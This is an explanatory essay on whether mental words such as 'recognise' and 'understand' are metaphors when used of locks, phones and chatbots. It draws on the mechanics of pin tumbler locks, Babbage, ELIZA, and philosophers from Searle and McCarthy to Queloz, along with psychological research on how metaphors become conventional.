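# Does a Lock Recognise Its Key? Human Words for Machines and Whether They Mislead

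## What does it mean to say that a lock recognises its key?

A door lock opens to one key and stays shut to others, but nobody thinks it recognises its key. Yet people now commonly say that a phone recognises its owner's face or that a chatbot understands a question. *Anthropomorphism* is describing or treating something that is not human as if it had human traits such as thoughts, aims or feelings. Critics hold that "recognise" and "understand" are only metaphors when applied to machines, and bad ones, because they make machines seem to have minds. Others reply that the words have acquired a harmless technical meaning, or that they are literally true of some machines. The dispute is about what the words mean, what goes on inside the machines, and how the wording affects the people who hear it. Locks and similar devices often come up in these arguments, and the lock is a useful place to start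 because its whole mechanism is open to view.

### How the lock works

The most common door lock is the pin tumbler lock, which Linus Yale Jr. patented in its present form in 1861. A metal cylinder, called the plug, sits inside a fixed housing. When the plug turns, a cam at its far end draws back the bolt. A row of holes runs down through the housing into the plug. Each hole contains two small pins, one on top of the other, with a spring above them. Without a key in the lock, the springs push the pins down, so the upper pin in each hole lies across the boundary between the housing and the plug and stops the plug from turning.

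As the key slides in, the cuts along its edge lift the pins. The right cut brings the gap between the upper and lower pin level with the boundary, which locksmiths call the shear line. A cut that is too deep leaves the upper pin across the line, and one that is too shallow pushes the lower pin across it. The plug turns only when every gap is at the line, so one wrong cut stops it.

An imaginary lock has five pins, and its keys can be cut to six depths at each pin. Only one of the 6⁵ = 7,776 possible patterns of cuts opens the lock, which gives a rough measure of how selective it is. Picking out that pattern takes log₂ 7,776, or about 12.9, yes-or-no answers, so a random key is slightly more likely to open the lock than a person is to guess thirteen coin tosses in a row.

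A lock recognises its key only in the sense that it responds selectively, so what it does depends on a feature of what goes into it. That feature is how high the object lifts each pin, and anything that lifts the pins to the right heights will open the lock. A burglar can do it without a key by lifting the pins one at a time with a pick. One particular key counts as "its" key because the locksmith matched the two and the owner carries it.

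Master keys show this even more plainly. In a block of flats, each tenant's key opens one door and the caretaker's key opens them all. To arrange this, the locksmith puts a third, short pin between the upper and lower pins, so that each stack has two gaps and can line up at either of two heights. Suppose the tenant's key to the invented lock has the depths 2-4-1-5-3 and the master key has 4-1-3-2-5. Both keys turn the plug and move the bolt in the same way, and once the key is out, the springs return the pins to where they were, leaving no trace of which key was used. Other keys would also open the lock. Each of the five stacks can line up at either of its two heights regardless of the others, so 2⁵ = 32 patterns work, including thirty that match neither key. For example, 2-1-1-2-3 combines three of the tenant's depths with two of the caretaker's. A porter who knows the tenant and the caretaker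 by sight also lets both of them in, but can say afterwards which of them came.

### The argument from the lock

The argument that people build on such examples runs like this:

1. A lock responds selectively to keys.
2. Nobody thinks that a lock recognises its key, except as a manner of speaking.
3. A phone that unlocks to a face, or a chatbot that answers a question, also only responds selectively to what goes into it.
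4. So "recognise" and "understand" are a manner of speaking, a metaphor, when people use them of phones and chatbots.

The argument depends on the word "only" in step 3. Without it, the step is true but does not support the conclusion. The phone responds selectively to faces, but so does the porter, who nods to tenants and stops strangers, and nobody infers that the porter recognises no one. The example of the lock does show that selective response is not enough for recognition. The conclusion about the phone also requires the premise that the phone does nothing more than the lock does, or at least nothing more of the relevant kind.

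The qualification is needed because a phone does many things that a lock does not, and some of them, such as playing music, have no bearing on whether it recognises a face. The relevant difference could be an inner state that stands for the owner, the capacity to be wrong about who is there, or conscious experience. Two people can agree about every fact of how a phone works and still disagree about step 3, because they have different candidates in mind. A lock has none of these things, so comparing the phone with a lock cannot settle which of them matters.

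Judging the step also requires some idea of what the machines are. Most current systems for recognising faces or producing text are *neural networks*, which consist of a very large number of simple arithmetical units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and another adjustable number b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). A training program sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error.

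In one common design for face recognition, a network is trained to turn pictures of faces into lists of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give lists that lie close together. The phone stores the owner's list. When somebody looks at the phone, it computes a new list and unlocks if the distance between the two is below a set limit. This resembles a lock, with the stored list as the pins and the face as the key. But a locksmith chose the one pattern that fits the lock, whereas no engineer wrote down which arrangements of light and shadow count as the owner with a new beard. A critic can say that the phone is still a lock, only with many more pins. Step 3 assumes an answer to whether it is more than that.

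A *large language model*, the technology behind chatbots, is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Software first splits the text into pieces, which are words or parts of words. The network computes a probability for every piece that might come next, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The comparison with a lock fits these models less well. A lock holds one pattern of pins, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces can receive 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different messages of twenty pieces, and no machine could store a separate reply to each. The model must therefore have some way of handling messages that nobody foresaw. This doesn't show that it understands them, but it does mean that the claim that it "just matches patterns, like a lock" needs evidence.

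### What people use the comparison for

People compare machines to locks for different purposes, often in nearly the same words. One purpose is to deflate a claim about a machine. The lock example appears to have no single author. It belongs to a type in which a writer picks a simple device that everyone describes in mental terms but no one credits with a mind. The closest published example is probably the automatic door in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle remarked that we say a door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, much as we say that an adding machine knows how to add. He thought the habit natural, since tools extend our own purposes, but he added that "no philosophical ice is cut by such examples". On his account, the door does not understand instructions from its cell in the sense in which he understands English.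 He was arguing against the view that a computer with the right program would literally understand the stories fed to it, and he later developed the remark into a general distinction between literal and as-if attributions of mind.

Another version of the deflating use concerns harm more than truth. In *Lost in Translation*, Māris Kūlis argues that "bad metaphors" equating artificial with human intelligence add unintended meanings, which distort what people understand and expect of the technology. This complaint is separate from Searle's. "The door knows when to open" is false if taken literally, yet it has probably never misled anyone about doors. Showing that a word is a metaphor therefore does not show that it does damage. That requires looking at how the word affects the people who hear it.

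The same sort of device can serve the opposite purpose of placing simple machines and minds on one scale. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Someone who agrees can say that the lock does recognise its key in an extremely thin sense, that the phone recognises its owner in a thicker one, and that the porter is further along the same scale. This person accepts step 3 but rejects step 2, and with it the conclusion that the word is a mere metaphor. Searle replied to McCarthy that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this refutes itself. That seems too quick, since physics puts ice and molten iron on one scale of temperature without losing the difference between them. But a defender of the scale does have to explain what increases along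 it. "Selective response" is not enough by itself, because a lock with twelve pins is far more selective than one with five but no more like a porter.

Finally, the comparison can simply explain a mechanism, without implying anything about minds. Kiowa County Press' *Curious Kids* tells young readers that a key is much like a password, except that it is encoded by grinding a piece of metal. It explains that both are secure only if there are so many possible ones that the right one is hard to guess, and so advises never posting a photograph of a house key. Similarly, the chemist Emil Fischer used lock and key in 1894 to describe the fit between an enzyme and the substance it acts on.

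### Babbage's engine and Weizenbaum's chatbot

People used mental words for machinery, and worried that those words needed explaining, before there were electronic computers. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that he never completed. One of his difficulties was carrying. When the digits in a column add up to ten or more, the machine has to add one to the next column, which may then have to carry in turn. Adding 1 to 999,999, for example, causes a carry in every column. Babbage calculated how long this takes in *On the Mathematical Powers of the Calculating Engine*, a manuscript of December 1837. In an engine with forty digits, the addition itself takes nine units of time, but carries made one after another can take up to 39 more.

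His remedy was a mechanism that would "foresee" a carry. His example was 123,456 + 346,601. Adding each column without carrying gives 469,057, with a one still to carry into the thousands column. That column already stands at nine, so this carry will cause another. If the nine can set the mechanism beforehand, both carries happen in one movement and the wheels go straight to 470,057.

Babbage added a footnote to the word "foresee". He wrote that the analogy between such mechanisms and the operations of the mind had "almost forced upon me the figurative employment of the same terms". He accepted that the terms were figurative, but kept them because they were convenient and expressive and the alternative was long circumlocution. He explained that "the engine knows" means that one of many possible results has occurred, and that a change in the arrangement of the engine's parts now compels it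 to continue in a predetermined way. With small changes, this also describes a lock. One of 7,776 patterns has gone in, the pins have shifted, and the plug is free to turn.

The psychologist Christopher Green, in *Was Babbage's Analytical Engine an Instrument of Psychological Research?*, reads the footnote as saying that Babbage used such words as shorthand, and concludes that Babbage did not take his engine for a kind of intelligence. People around him were less guarded. In 1833 Lady Byron called an earlier, simpler machine of his "the thinking machine". When the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea wrote that the Analytical Engine was not a thinking being but an automaton, her daughter Ada Lovelace, who translated him, added a note that this should not be taken too strictly, since the engine was capable of "feeling about" to discover which of several contingencies had occurred. Green notes that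 the manuscript with Babbage's explanation stayed unpublished until 1973, so the words circulated for well over a century without it. Readers may likewise miss the explanation when any writer defines a mental word carefully in one place and uses it freely in others. Programmers later misled themselves by naming a routine UNDERSTAND before it understood anything, a habit that Drew McDermott attacked in 1976 as the "wishful mnemonic".

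The people describing Babbage's machine supplied the mental words, but in the 1960s it became clear that a machine's own output could also prompt people to use them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. If someone typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, the program asked whether her boyfriend had made her come here. ELIZA is about as close to a lock as a conversational program can be, because certain words in the input trigger certain reply templates. Users still began to credit it with understanding and motives, including some who knew well how it worked. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that very short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

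This tendency is now called the *ELIZA effect*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it as people's readiness to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols produced by a computer. In his simplest example, a cash machine displays "THANK YOU" and a naive customer might take this for gratitude.

We know less than the story suggests about how far ELIZA's users were deluded. Weizenbaum reported what he had seen but did not measure anyone's beliefs. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many users avoided questions that would make the program talk nonsense, which suggests that they knew its limits well and wanted to keep the illusion going. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies computational media, has argued that long sessions usually turned into a kind of play. For a while, a person pretending that the program understands may type the same things as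 a person who believes it does.

ELIZA is also limited as evidence about later systems. The ELIZA effect is, by definition, reading more understanding into a program than is warranted. ELIZA's script is short and anyone can read it, so it is easy to say how much was warranted. Calling a user's reaction to a present-day chatbot an ELIZA effect assumes that the chatbot, too, does nothing beyond releasing replies, which repeats step 3.

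## Is "recognise" or "understand" a metaphor when said of a machine?

Whether someone reads too much understanding into a chatbot depends partly on what "understand" means when people say it of a machine. A word applied to a new thing can gain a second meaning, lose its old one almost entirely, or remain a metaphor. "Mouse" gained a second meaning because the computer device had the shape and tail of the animal. "Computer" was a job title for a person who did calculations until the middle of the twentieth century, but it now refers to machines so widely that the older sense needs explaining. "The engine is complaining" is still a figure of speech. "Recognise" and "understand" might be like any of these. They might also apply to some machines in exactly the sense in which they apply to people, and a few philosophers think that saying a machine recognises or understands something makes no sense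 at all.

### How a figure of speech can turn into evidence

The British physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis thinks these words are metaphors whose origin people have forgotten. In *Why the Mind Is Not a Computer* (2004), a critical dictionary of seventeen terms, he objects to a three-step way of thinking. A word such as "remember" first applies literally to people. Engineers then apply it to machines as a metaphor, because a machine stores something and gives it back later. Finally, people forget that the word was a metaphor and take the fact that machines "remember" as evidence that they do some of what minds do. The reasoning is circular, since engineers used the word for machines only because they had likened them to minds.

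His entry on "information" gives an example of this circularity. According to Dickinson's 2005 review, which shares the book's title, *Why the Mind is Not a Computer*, he argues that a book or a hard disc holds only potential information until it informs someone. A theorist who calls the disc's contents information, and then explains consciousness as information processing, has therefore already assumed a conscious reader.

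Tallis was writing mostly about the brain, but brain scientists and computer scientists borrow words from each other. Floridi and Nobre call this conceptual borrowing in *Anthropomorphising machines and computerising minds* (*Minds and Machines*, 2024). Researchers in a new science lack words for what they study, so they take them from neighbouring sciences, along with some of what the words implied there. Artificial intelligence researchers took "neuron", "memory", "learning" and "attention" from psychology and brain science, where researchers had themselves taken "encoding", "channel" and "signal-to-noise ratio" from engineering. The shared vocabulary makes brains and computers sound alike before anyone has compared them.

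The two senses of a word can differ greatly, as they do for "attention". In psychology, it means the processes that prioritise whatever is relevant to what a person or animal is doing. In a language model, it is a calculation. For each piece of text, the network computes a score for every piece it can draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the lists of numbers that represent those pieces. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Floridi and Nobre call the similarities between the two senses superficial and negligible. That seems a little harsh, because both involve giving some inputs more influence than others, but nothing in the averaging corresponds to concentrating or being distracted.

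John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", chose the name deliberately. He explained why in a televised debate in 1973, which Floridi and Nobre quote. He and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had collected papers under the cautious title "Automata Studies", and he was disappointed that the papers were about automata. When he sought money for a summer study in 1956, he decided to name the goal openly. Others tried "complex information processing", which he thought was neutral but useless because it did not identify the field.

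Tallis is right that common usage is no evidence that machines think. But machines might still think, and a word's history does not settle what it means now. Electric "current" began as a comparison with flowing water, and physicists who use the word today are not misled by the comparison. "Alcohol" comes from the Arabic name of a fine metallic powder that people wore as eyeliner. Alchemists extended it to any refined essence, and chemists later narrowed it to a class of compounds. Floridi and Nobre, who tell this story, expect the technical terms of AI to lose their misleading associations in time too. Tallis's complaint holds against a particular word only if people have forgotten the comparison but still draw the old conclusions from it. Psychological research on how metaphors become familiar bears on whether that happens.

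### Thirsty lawns and thermostats with beliefs

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle separated three kinds of statement. "I am thirsty" reports a mental state. "My lawn is thirsty" is an *as-if attribution*, which describes a thing as though it had a mental state without claiming that it has one. The third kind attributes meaning to something like a French sentence, which has meaning only because people use it to mean something. Searle can therefore accept that a chatbot's text is meaningful while denying that the machine understands it.

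He argues that the kinds must be kept apart because otherwise everything would have a mind. Water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were looking for the easiest way. If that were enough for wanting and looking, we could no longer use the words to distinguish anything.

Searle's favourite target was McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three beliefs, that it was too hot, too cold, or just right. Searle tells this as a joke, but *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) lists the same three beliefs and argues for ascribing them.

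For McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but hardly useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without them. He admitted that he insisted on the example partly to provoke, but he also chose it because a simple case makes it clearer what the ascription involves.

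His method is to judge a whole set of beliefs at once. He writes B(s, p) for "the machine, when in state s, believes the sentence p", so a choice of B amounts to a complete list of what the machine believes in each of its states. Seven criteria then decide whether the list is a good one:

- The beliefs include the more obvious consequences of one another.
- They change in a reasonable way, for instance when the machine observes something.
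- They are as consistent as possible.
- If some of them express goals, the machine does what it believes will achieve those goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless there is reason to ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
- Where the case calls for it, the list includes beliefs about the machine's own beliefs.
- Of two lists that account for the same behaviour, the shorter is better.

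The thermostat in the example switches the heating off one degree above the set temperature, switches it on one degree below, and leaves it alone in between. Three beliefs and one goal, that the room should be all right, account for everything it does. The last criterion rules out any more, so the thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on. By the same criterion, a stone has no beliefs, because beliefs would not help explain anything it does. Complexity does not matter much either. McCarthy remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats but that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to them.

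The vocabulary becomes more useful when several devices work together. McCarthy's house had a thermostat on each floor and another for the hot water, and one day it was too hot upstairs. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. The cause could instead have been that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. The mental words sort the possible faults into failed attempts and false beliefs, which a plumber would look for in different places.

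The lock barely passes these tests. Someone could attribute one belief to it, that the right key is in, but saying that a faulty lock "believes that this is the wrong key" doesn't help a locksmith who can see that a pin has jammed. Saying "the phone thinks you are your sister" does help the phone's owner, who cannot inspect the numbers that represent her face. She learns what kind of error has occurred and that scanning her face again might fix it.

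Even McCarthy, who wrote that a thermostat may believe the room is too cold, saw no need to say that it understands the concept of "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat. He wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, without first deciding whether a machine had a mind. Someone who follows him can accept "the phone recognises her" while rejecting "the phone understands who she is".

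The weak point in McCarthy's condition is the phrase "the same information". If I hear that a woman believes the room is too cold, I can expect her to say so when asked, perhaps to put on a jumper, and to be surprised by a thermometer that reads thirty degrees. If I hear the same about a thermostat, I can expect only that the heating will come on. The thermostat therefore fails the condition unless only some of the information has to be the same, in which case McCarthy needs to say which part.

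Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who shared much of McCarthy's outlook, made prediction the centre of the theory. Taking what he called the *intentional stance* towards a system means treating it as having beliefs and aims, and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. People take this stance towards a chess program when they expect it to save its queen. "True Believers" (1981) argues that anything whose behaviour can be predicted this way, reliably and in rich detail, really is a believer, and that being a believer requires nothing more.

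Daniel Dennett saw the same danger as Searle and tested his own view on a lectern. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. We would then correctly predict that it will stay put, but we knew that already. Since the belief and the wish don't improve our predictions, there is no reason to ascribe them to the lectern. The same applies to running water, because we can already predict its path from the slope of the ground.

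Searle's side can answer that this makes having a mind depend on how ignorant the observer is. A being who could predict my behaviour from physics would not need to mention my beliefs, but I would still have them. Dennett agreed that I would, and used a similar case to defend his own view. He imagined Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker placing an order for shares. They would still miss something real if they did not see that quite different movements, such as writing a letter, would have placed the same order. On his view, beliefs and wishes belong to a pattern that holds across many physical ways of doing the same thing, and the pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to predict behaviour.

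A harder objection is that the same behaviour can come from very different machinery. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a vast stored table. Taking the intentional stance would let us predict the machine perfectly, yet hardly anyone would say that it understood. Dennett replied that no machine could hold such a table, and the earlier count of possible twenty-piece messages shows why. This is a good answer about actual machines, but if we are reassured because they have no such table, then their inner workings matter to us as well as the predictions, as the critic claims.

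### Whether only living beings can understand

Searle's as-if statements are false when taken literally. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that saying a brain believes, decides or interprets is senseless rather than false. They call this the *mereological fallacy*, the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole. We learn to use "understands" from what people do, such as following an instruction, explaining it to someone else or asking a sensible question about it. A brain does none of these things, so in their view no experiment could show that it understands.

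The fallacy Bennett and Hacker describe does not apply directly to a phone, because a phone is not part of an animal. But the idea behind it, which they took from Ludwig Wittgenstein, still applies. He wrote that only of a living human being, and of what resembles one in its behaviour, can we say that it sees, is deaf or is conscious. On this view, we clearly cannot say such things of a lock. A chatbot is much harder to place, because it follows instructions, explains them and asks sensible questions about them, yet in nearly every other respect behaves like nothing alive. Wittgenstein's remark does not specify how much resemblance is enough.

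Dennett, who debated Bennett and Hacker, objected that scientists often describe parts of a person in these words, understand one another and test what they say, which would be strange if the sentences were nonsense. He thought that a part of a person can have a watered-down version of a belief, and that scientists can legitimately explain the whole person by such parts. Bennett and Hacker answered that ascribing even a watered-down belief to a part makes no sense if nothing would count as the part having it.

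Brooker, Dutton and Mair draw a much more relaxed conclusion from Wittgenstein's ideas in *The new ghosts in the machine*. They describe people who work with AI systems and say things like "why's it doing that now?" without committing themselves to any theory of mind. Such talk saves a long technical account, much as drivers talk about their cars without explaining internal combustion. On this view, the wording becomes a problem when someone treats it as a discovery. Their example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Brooker and colleagues, its makers did not hold that it knew how to play Go, or even that it was playing. But the titles of their papers use the word "mastering", which Brooker and colleagues see as a move from engineering into philosophy.

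The American philosopher Alva Noë makes the most sweeping denial. In his 2024 essay *Rage against the machine*, he writes that computers do not actually do anything, not even compute. He thinks any intelligence associated with a pencil or a calculator belongs to the people who invented it and use it, and that the same holds for digital machines.

Noë supports this by arguing that resistance is part of activities such as playing the piano and talking. A piano requires a certain posture and certain hand movements, and no learner can simply comply. Playing grows out of the struggle with these requirements, so a pianist is quite different from a player piano, which meets them all. Speakers likewise question each other's choice of words, ask for clarification and argue about what was meant, and in doing so they change the language. Machines, in his view, make moves in games that people have set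 up, but they have no concerns of their own and invent no new games. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 tests whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation. Noë thinks Turing hid the difference between people and machines by replacing speech with typing and life with a game.

The comparison with a pencil is doubtful. Someone who writes a letter with a pencil knows what it says, but someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter from a language she cannot read does not supply the understanding herself, and no engineer wrote the translation rules. Noë could reply that the intelligence belongs to the millions of people who wrote the training text. That is a reasonable account of its origin, but a student also gets most of what she knows from other people.

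Noë's account also fits some words better than others. Thinking, in the full sense, plausibly includes being dissatisfied with one's thoughts. But recognising a face usually involves no struggle, and a porter who nods to a tenant without hesitation has recognised her. Mathematicians have given "compute" an exact sense, which machines satisfy. Noë can insist that this sense leaves out what people do when they calculate. He would then be claiming that the word has one meaning for people and another for machines, which is a much weaker claim than that machines do not compute.

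### Whether science can widen the words

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the American philosopher Carrie Figdor rejects the assumption that the human case sets the standard for what words like "understand" mean. Biologists write that fruit flies decide, plants prefer and nerve cells anticipate. Figdor argues that they mean this literally and may well be right, because research can show that a word covers more than its first users supposed. Similarly, "acid" once simply meant sour, but chemists no longer use taste to decide what counts as an acid.

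Her best evidence is the *drift-diffusion model*, a mathematical model that psychologists use to describe quick choices between two options. A running total x starts between two limits and changes at each small step by vΔt plus random noise, where v measures how strongly the evidence favours one option and Δt is the length of the step. When x reaches a limit, the person chooses the corresponding option. If the evidence is weak, v is small, so the choice takes longer and is more often wrong. Researchers have found this pattern in people judging which way a cloud of dots is moving and in fruit flies choosing between two strengths of a smell. If "deciding" names the process that the model describes, then the flies decide.

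Figdor's cases are living things, but the argument can also be applied to machines, where it supports a literal reading of "the phone recognises her" better than one of "the chatbot understands her". Psychologists model recognition with signal detection theory. A person deciding whether she has seen a face before compares a sense of familiarity with a threshold. A low threshold makes her greet strangers, and a high one makes her pass friends by. The phone compares a distance with a limit, and setting that limit involves the same trade-off between letting strangers in and shutting the owner out. No model of human understanding is anywhere near as well confirmed.

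But two systems can fit the same equation and have little else in common. Signal detection theory also fits a smoke alarm, where a more sensitive setting misses fewer fires but gives more false alarms. A single equation describes both a weight bobbing on a spring and the charge in a simple electrical circuit. Physicists say that both literally oscillate, though the word comes from the Latin for swinging, but they don't say that the charge bobs up and down. The question for Figdor is whether "decide" and "recognise" are like "oscillate" or like "bob". We can't answer it by pointing to a shared model, because the weight and the charge share an equation and yet only one of the two words applies to both.

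### Carrying over part of a concept

The meanings of these words may still be changing, which would make a single verdict on them premature. Fabio Fossa, an Italian philosopher of technology, describes this as a game that speakers are still playing. Calling a self-driving car a tool, like a hammer, leaves out what is new about it, but saying that it drives itself brings in what Fossa, in *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*, calls a whole baggage of meanings and expectations, only part of which fits. The new use then affects the old one, so "intelligent" may come to mean something slightly different when people say it of each other.

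Speakers extend words in this way because they notice similarities, which Fossa points out are partly there by design. Engineers build such machines to perform, without supervision, functions that previously only organisms could perform. This explains why people use the words so readily, but it does not show that the words are right.

Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, which suggests he was willing to let usage settle the matter. Yet at the start of the same paper he called it absurd to settle the question by an opinion poll. Fossa quotes both remarks and sides with the second. If common usage were enough to make a choice of words right, nobody could criticise it, but people constantly argue about these words and give reasons.

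It is less clear who should judge the reasons. Some philosophers practise *conceptual engineering*, designing better concepts as well as analysing existing ones. In *On Travelling Concepts*, the Dutch philosopher Stokhof (2025) asks what gives philosophers the authority to say which concepts are better, and how they would get anyone else to adopt them. He prefers to think of concepts as travelling between settings. "Understanding" can serve a different purpose in each, though not every use is equally good. On this view, we need not find one essence of understanding that chatbots either have or lack, but it is still unclear what a person should conclude when she hears that a chatbot has understood her.

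In his manuscript *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz proposes that "understanding" and "reasoning", as people use them of language models, are metaphors by which a community adapts its concepts to something new, rather than literal descriptions or merely loose talk. His proposal is more definite than most because he explains what a concept is made of.

In *Evolving Minds, Evolving Language*, the slides of a talk on the manuscript, Queloz pictures a concept as a bow tie. On the left are the conditions under which we apply it. For "understanding", he lists grasping connections, handling new cases and compressing what one has learned into principles. On the right are the consequences, or what we feel entitled to conclude once we have applied the word. For these he lists trust in what the person says on the subject, consciousness and responsibility. The word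 is the knot in the middle, which lets us pass from any condition to any consequence. With people, we rarely need to examine each link, because the consequences usually come together. On his account, a metaphor opens the bow tie, and we can ask whether each link holds for the new case.

Suppose that a bank clerk understands compound interest. She sees how the rate, the time and the balance are related, and she can reduce this to one principle, that the bank adds each interest payment to the balance before calculating the next. At 4 per cent a year, £100 grows to £108.16 in two years. If the bank instead adds 1 per cent every quarter, the result is £108.29. She gets the second case right although nobody has shown it to her, while a clerk who had only memorised a table of yearly results would get it wrong or have no answer. Now suppose that a chatbot also gives £108.29, and customers say that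 it understands compound interest.

We trust the clerk with new cases because she works from a principle that covers them. This reason doesn't depend on what she is made of or what she feels, so it applies in part to the chatbot if its answers also come from something that functions like the principle. It applies only in part because, when a person can do a hard calculation, we also assume without checking that she can do an easy one and would notice an absurd result. That assumption rests on long experience of people. For a machine we have to test it separately, and we should trust the machine only as far as the tests support.

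None of the three conditions for understanding is about experience, so if a machine meets them all, that is no independent reason to think that calculating interest feels like anything to it. Queloz concludes that machines may have understanding without consciousness. We automatically infer consciousness from understanding because everyone we have ever described as understanding compound interest has been conscious.

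If a clerk understands a product and still gives a customer careless advice, we blame her, but only partly because she understands it. She could also have acted differently, she can answer for what she did, and a reprimand or the loss of her job would matter to her. A chatbot may meet the conditions for understanding without meeting any of these. So even if a chatbot understands, it doesn't follow that it is responsible for its advice, and we should ask instead whether the people who built it or put it into service are to blame.

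So "the chatbot understands compound interest" may justify relying on the chatbot for certain calculations without justifying sympathy or blame. Queloz uses this to explain why the public argument keeps repeating itself. People who say that chatbots simply do understand have noticed the links that hold and no longer feel that they are stretching the word, while those who say that chatbots simply don't have noticed the links that fail, so each side mistakes part of the concept for the whole. He also argues that a purely mechanical vocabulary would have to reintroduce the useful links in another form.

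The bow-tie model depends on sorting conditions from consequences correctly, and people can dispute where an item belongs. Queloz counts consciousness among the consequences of understanding, so a metaphor can leave it behind. Searle held that only a being capable of conscious thought can mean or understand anything. For him consciousness is a condition, so a machine that lacks it doesn't understand even in a reduced way. Separating conditions from consequences doesn't settle this dispute, but it shows that the dispute has little bearing on the interest calculation, since both philosophers can agree on how far to trust the answer.

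Queloz thinks the transfer should be guided by what he calls conceptual needs, the inferences that people have to draw to get on in their situation. He compares a concept to a key, which fits a situation when its pattern of inferences meshes with the ones we need, as a key's ridges mesh with the pins of a lock. But people need different things. A company that sells a chatbot would like customers to infer that they can trust it, while a customer needs to know when she cannot. This raises Stokhof's question about authority again. Also, needing to draw an inference does not make the inference sound. Queloz accepts this and also requires something in the machine to support the inferences, which he looks for in research on the inside of trained networks.

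### What a familiar metaphor still carries

Queloz's model describes how a careful person could use the word. Tallis feared that most people are not careful, and that once they stop noticing a metaphor they accept all its implications. *The Career of Metaphor* (2005), by the psychologists Bowdle and Gentner, presents a theory of how metaphors change as they grow familiar, which allows a more exact prediction.

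In their account, a new metaphor works as a comparison. They illustrate this with a line from Plato, "Socrates was a midwife". The listener matches the way a midwife helps a mother produce a child with the way Socrates helps a student produce an idea, so the mother corresponds to the student and the child to the idea. The listener then carries over other facts that connect with this structure. For example, the child was developing in the mother before the birth, so the listener infers that the idea was already developing in the student. The listener ignores facts that do not connect with the structure, such as a midwife's need for hot water.

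If people use the same word again and again for comparisons of the same kind, what those comparisons have in common becomes a second meaning of the word. "Roadblock" once meant only a barrier across a road and now also means any obstacle to a goal. The word is then a *conventional metaphor*, one so familiar that speakers no longer notice the transfer of meaning. Listeners can understand it by putting the thing described straight into a category, which is quicker than comparing. Bowdle and Gentner add that a comparison carries over only some properties, whereas a member of a category inherits everything that is true of the category.

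This supports Tallis less than it seems to, because the implications come from the new, abstract category, which contains only what the earlier comparisons had in common. In "a gene is a blueprint", the category is anything that provides a plan, so the gene inherits that and not the blue paper. If "understand" follows the same course, people will come to use it of machines to mean something like "responds correctly to what one means", without thinking of consciousness. According to the theory, then, a conventional metaphor should carry fewer of the old implications than Tallis supposed. The theory does suggest a slightly different danger, which is that people will apply everything in the new category to each new machine without checking whether it fits. If years of advertising have made "trustworthy" part of what people mean by a machine that understands, they will assume that every new chatbot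 is trustworthy.

Bowdle and Gentner tested the shift in three experiments that used grammar as a sign of how people process a figure of speech. "Science is like a glacier" has the form of a comparison, and dropping the "like" gives it the form of a categorisation. People preferred to keep the "like" when the figure was new and were more willing to drop it when the figure was conventional. In the last experiment, the researchers made new figures more familiar by showing participants the same word in several similes, and this shifted participants' preference towards the form without "like". The results support the claim that people process a metaphor differently as it becomes conventional. The experiments did not test whether people who read that a machine "understands" come to think of it as conscious, so they bear only indirectly on Tallis.

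Even the change in processing is disputed. Maravilla and Gentner, in *Do Relationality and Aptness Influence Conventionalization?*, still work with the idea, using "anchor", now a word for any source of stability, as an example. But *Roosters, Robins, and Alarm Clocks* (2006) compared familiarity with aptness, or how well the figure fits its subject, and found that aptness predicted people's preferences. Dulcinati, Mazzarella and colleagues, in *Processing metaphor*, controlled for aptness and found no clear effects of conventionality. If aptness is what counts, a mental word could start to work like an ordinary category as soon as it seems to fit a machine well, perhaps within one conversation with a fluent chatbot rather than after years of use.

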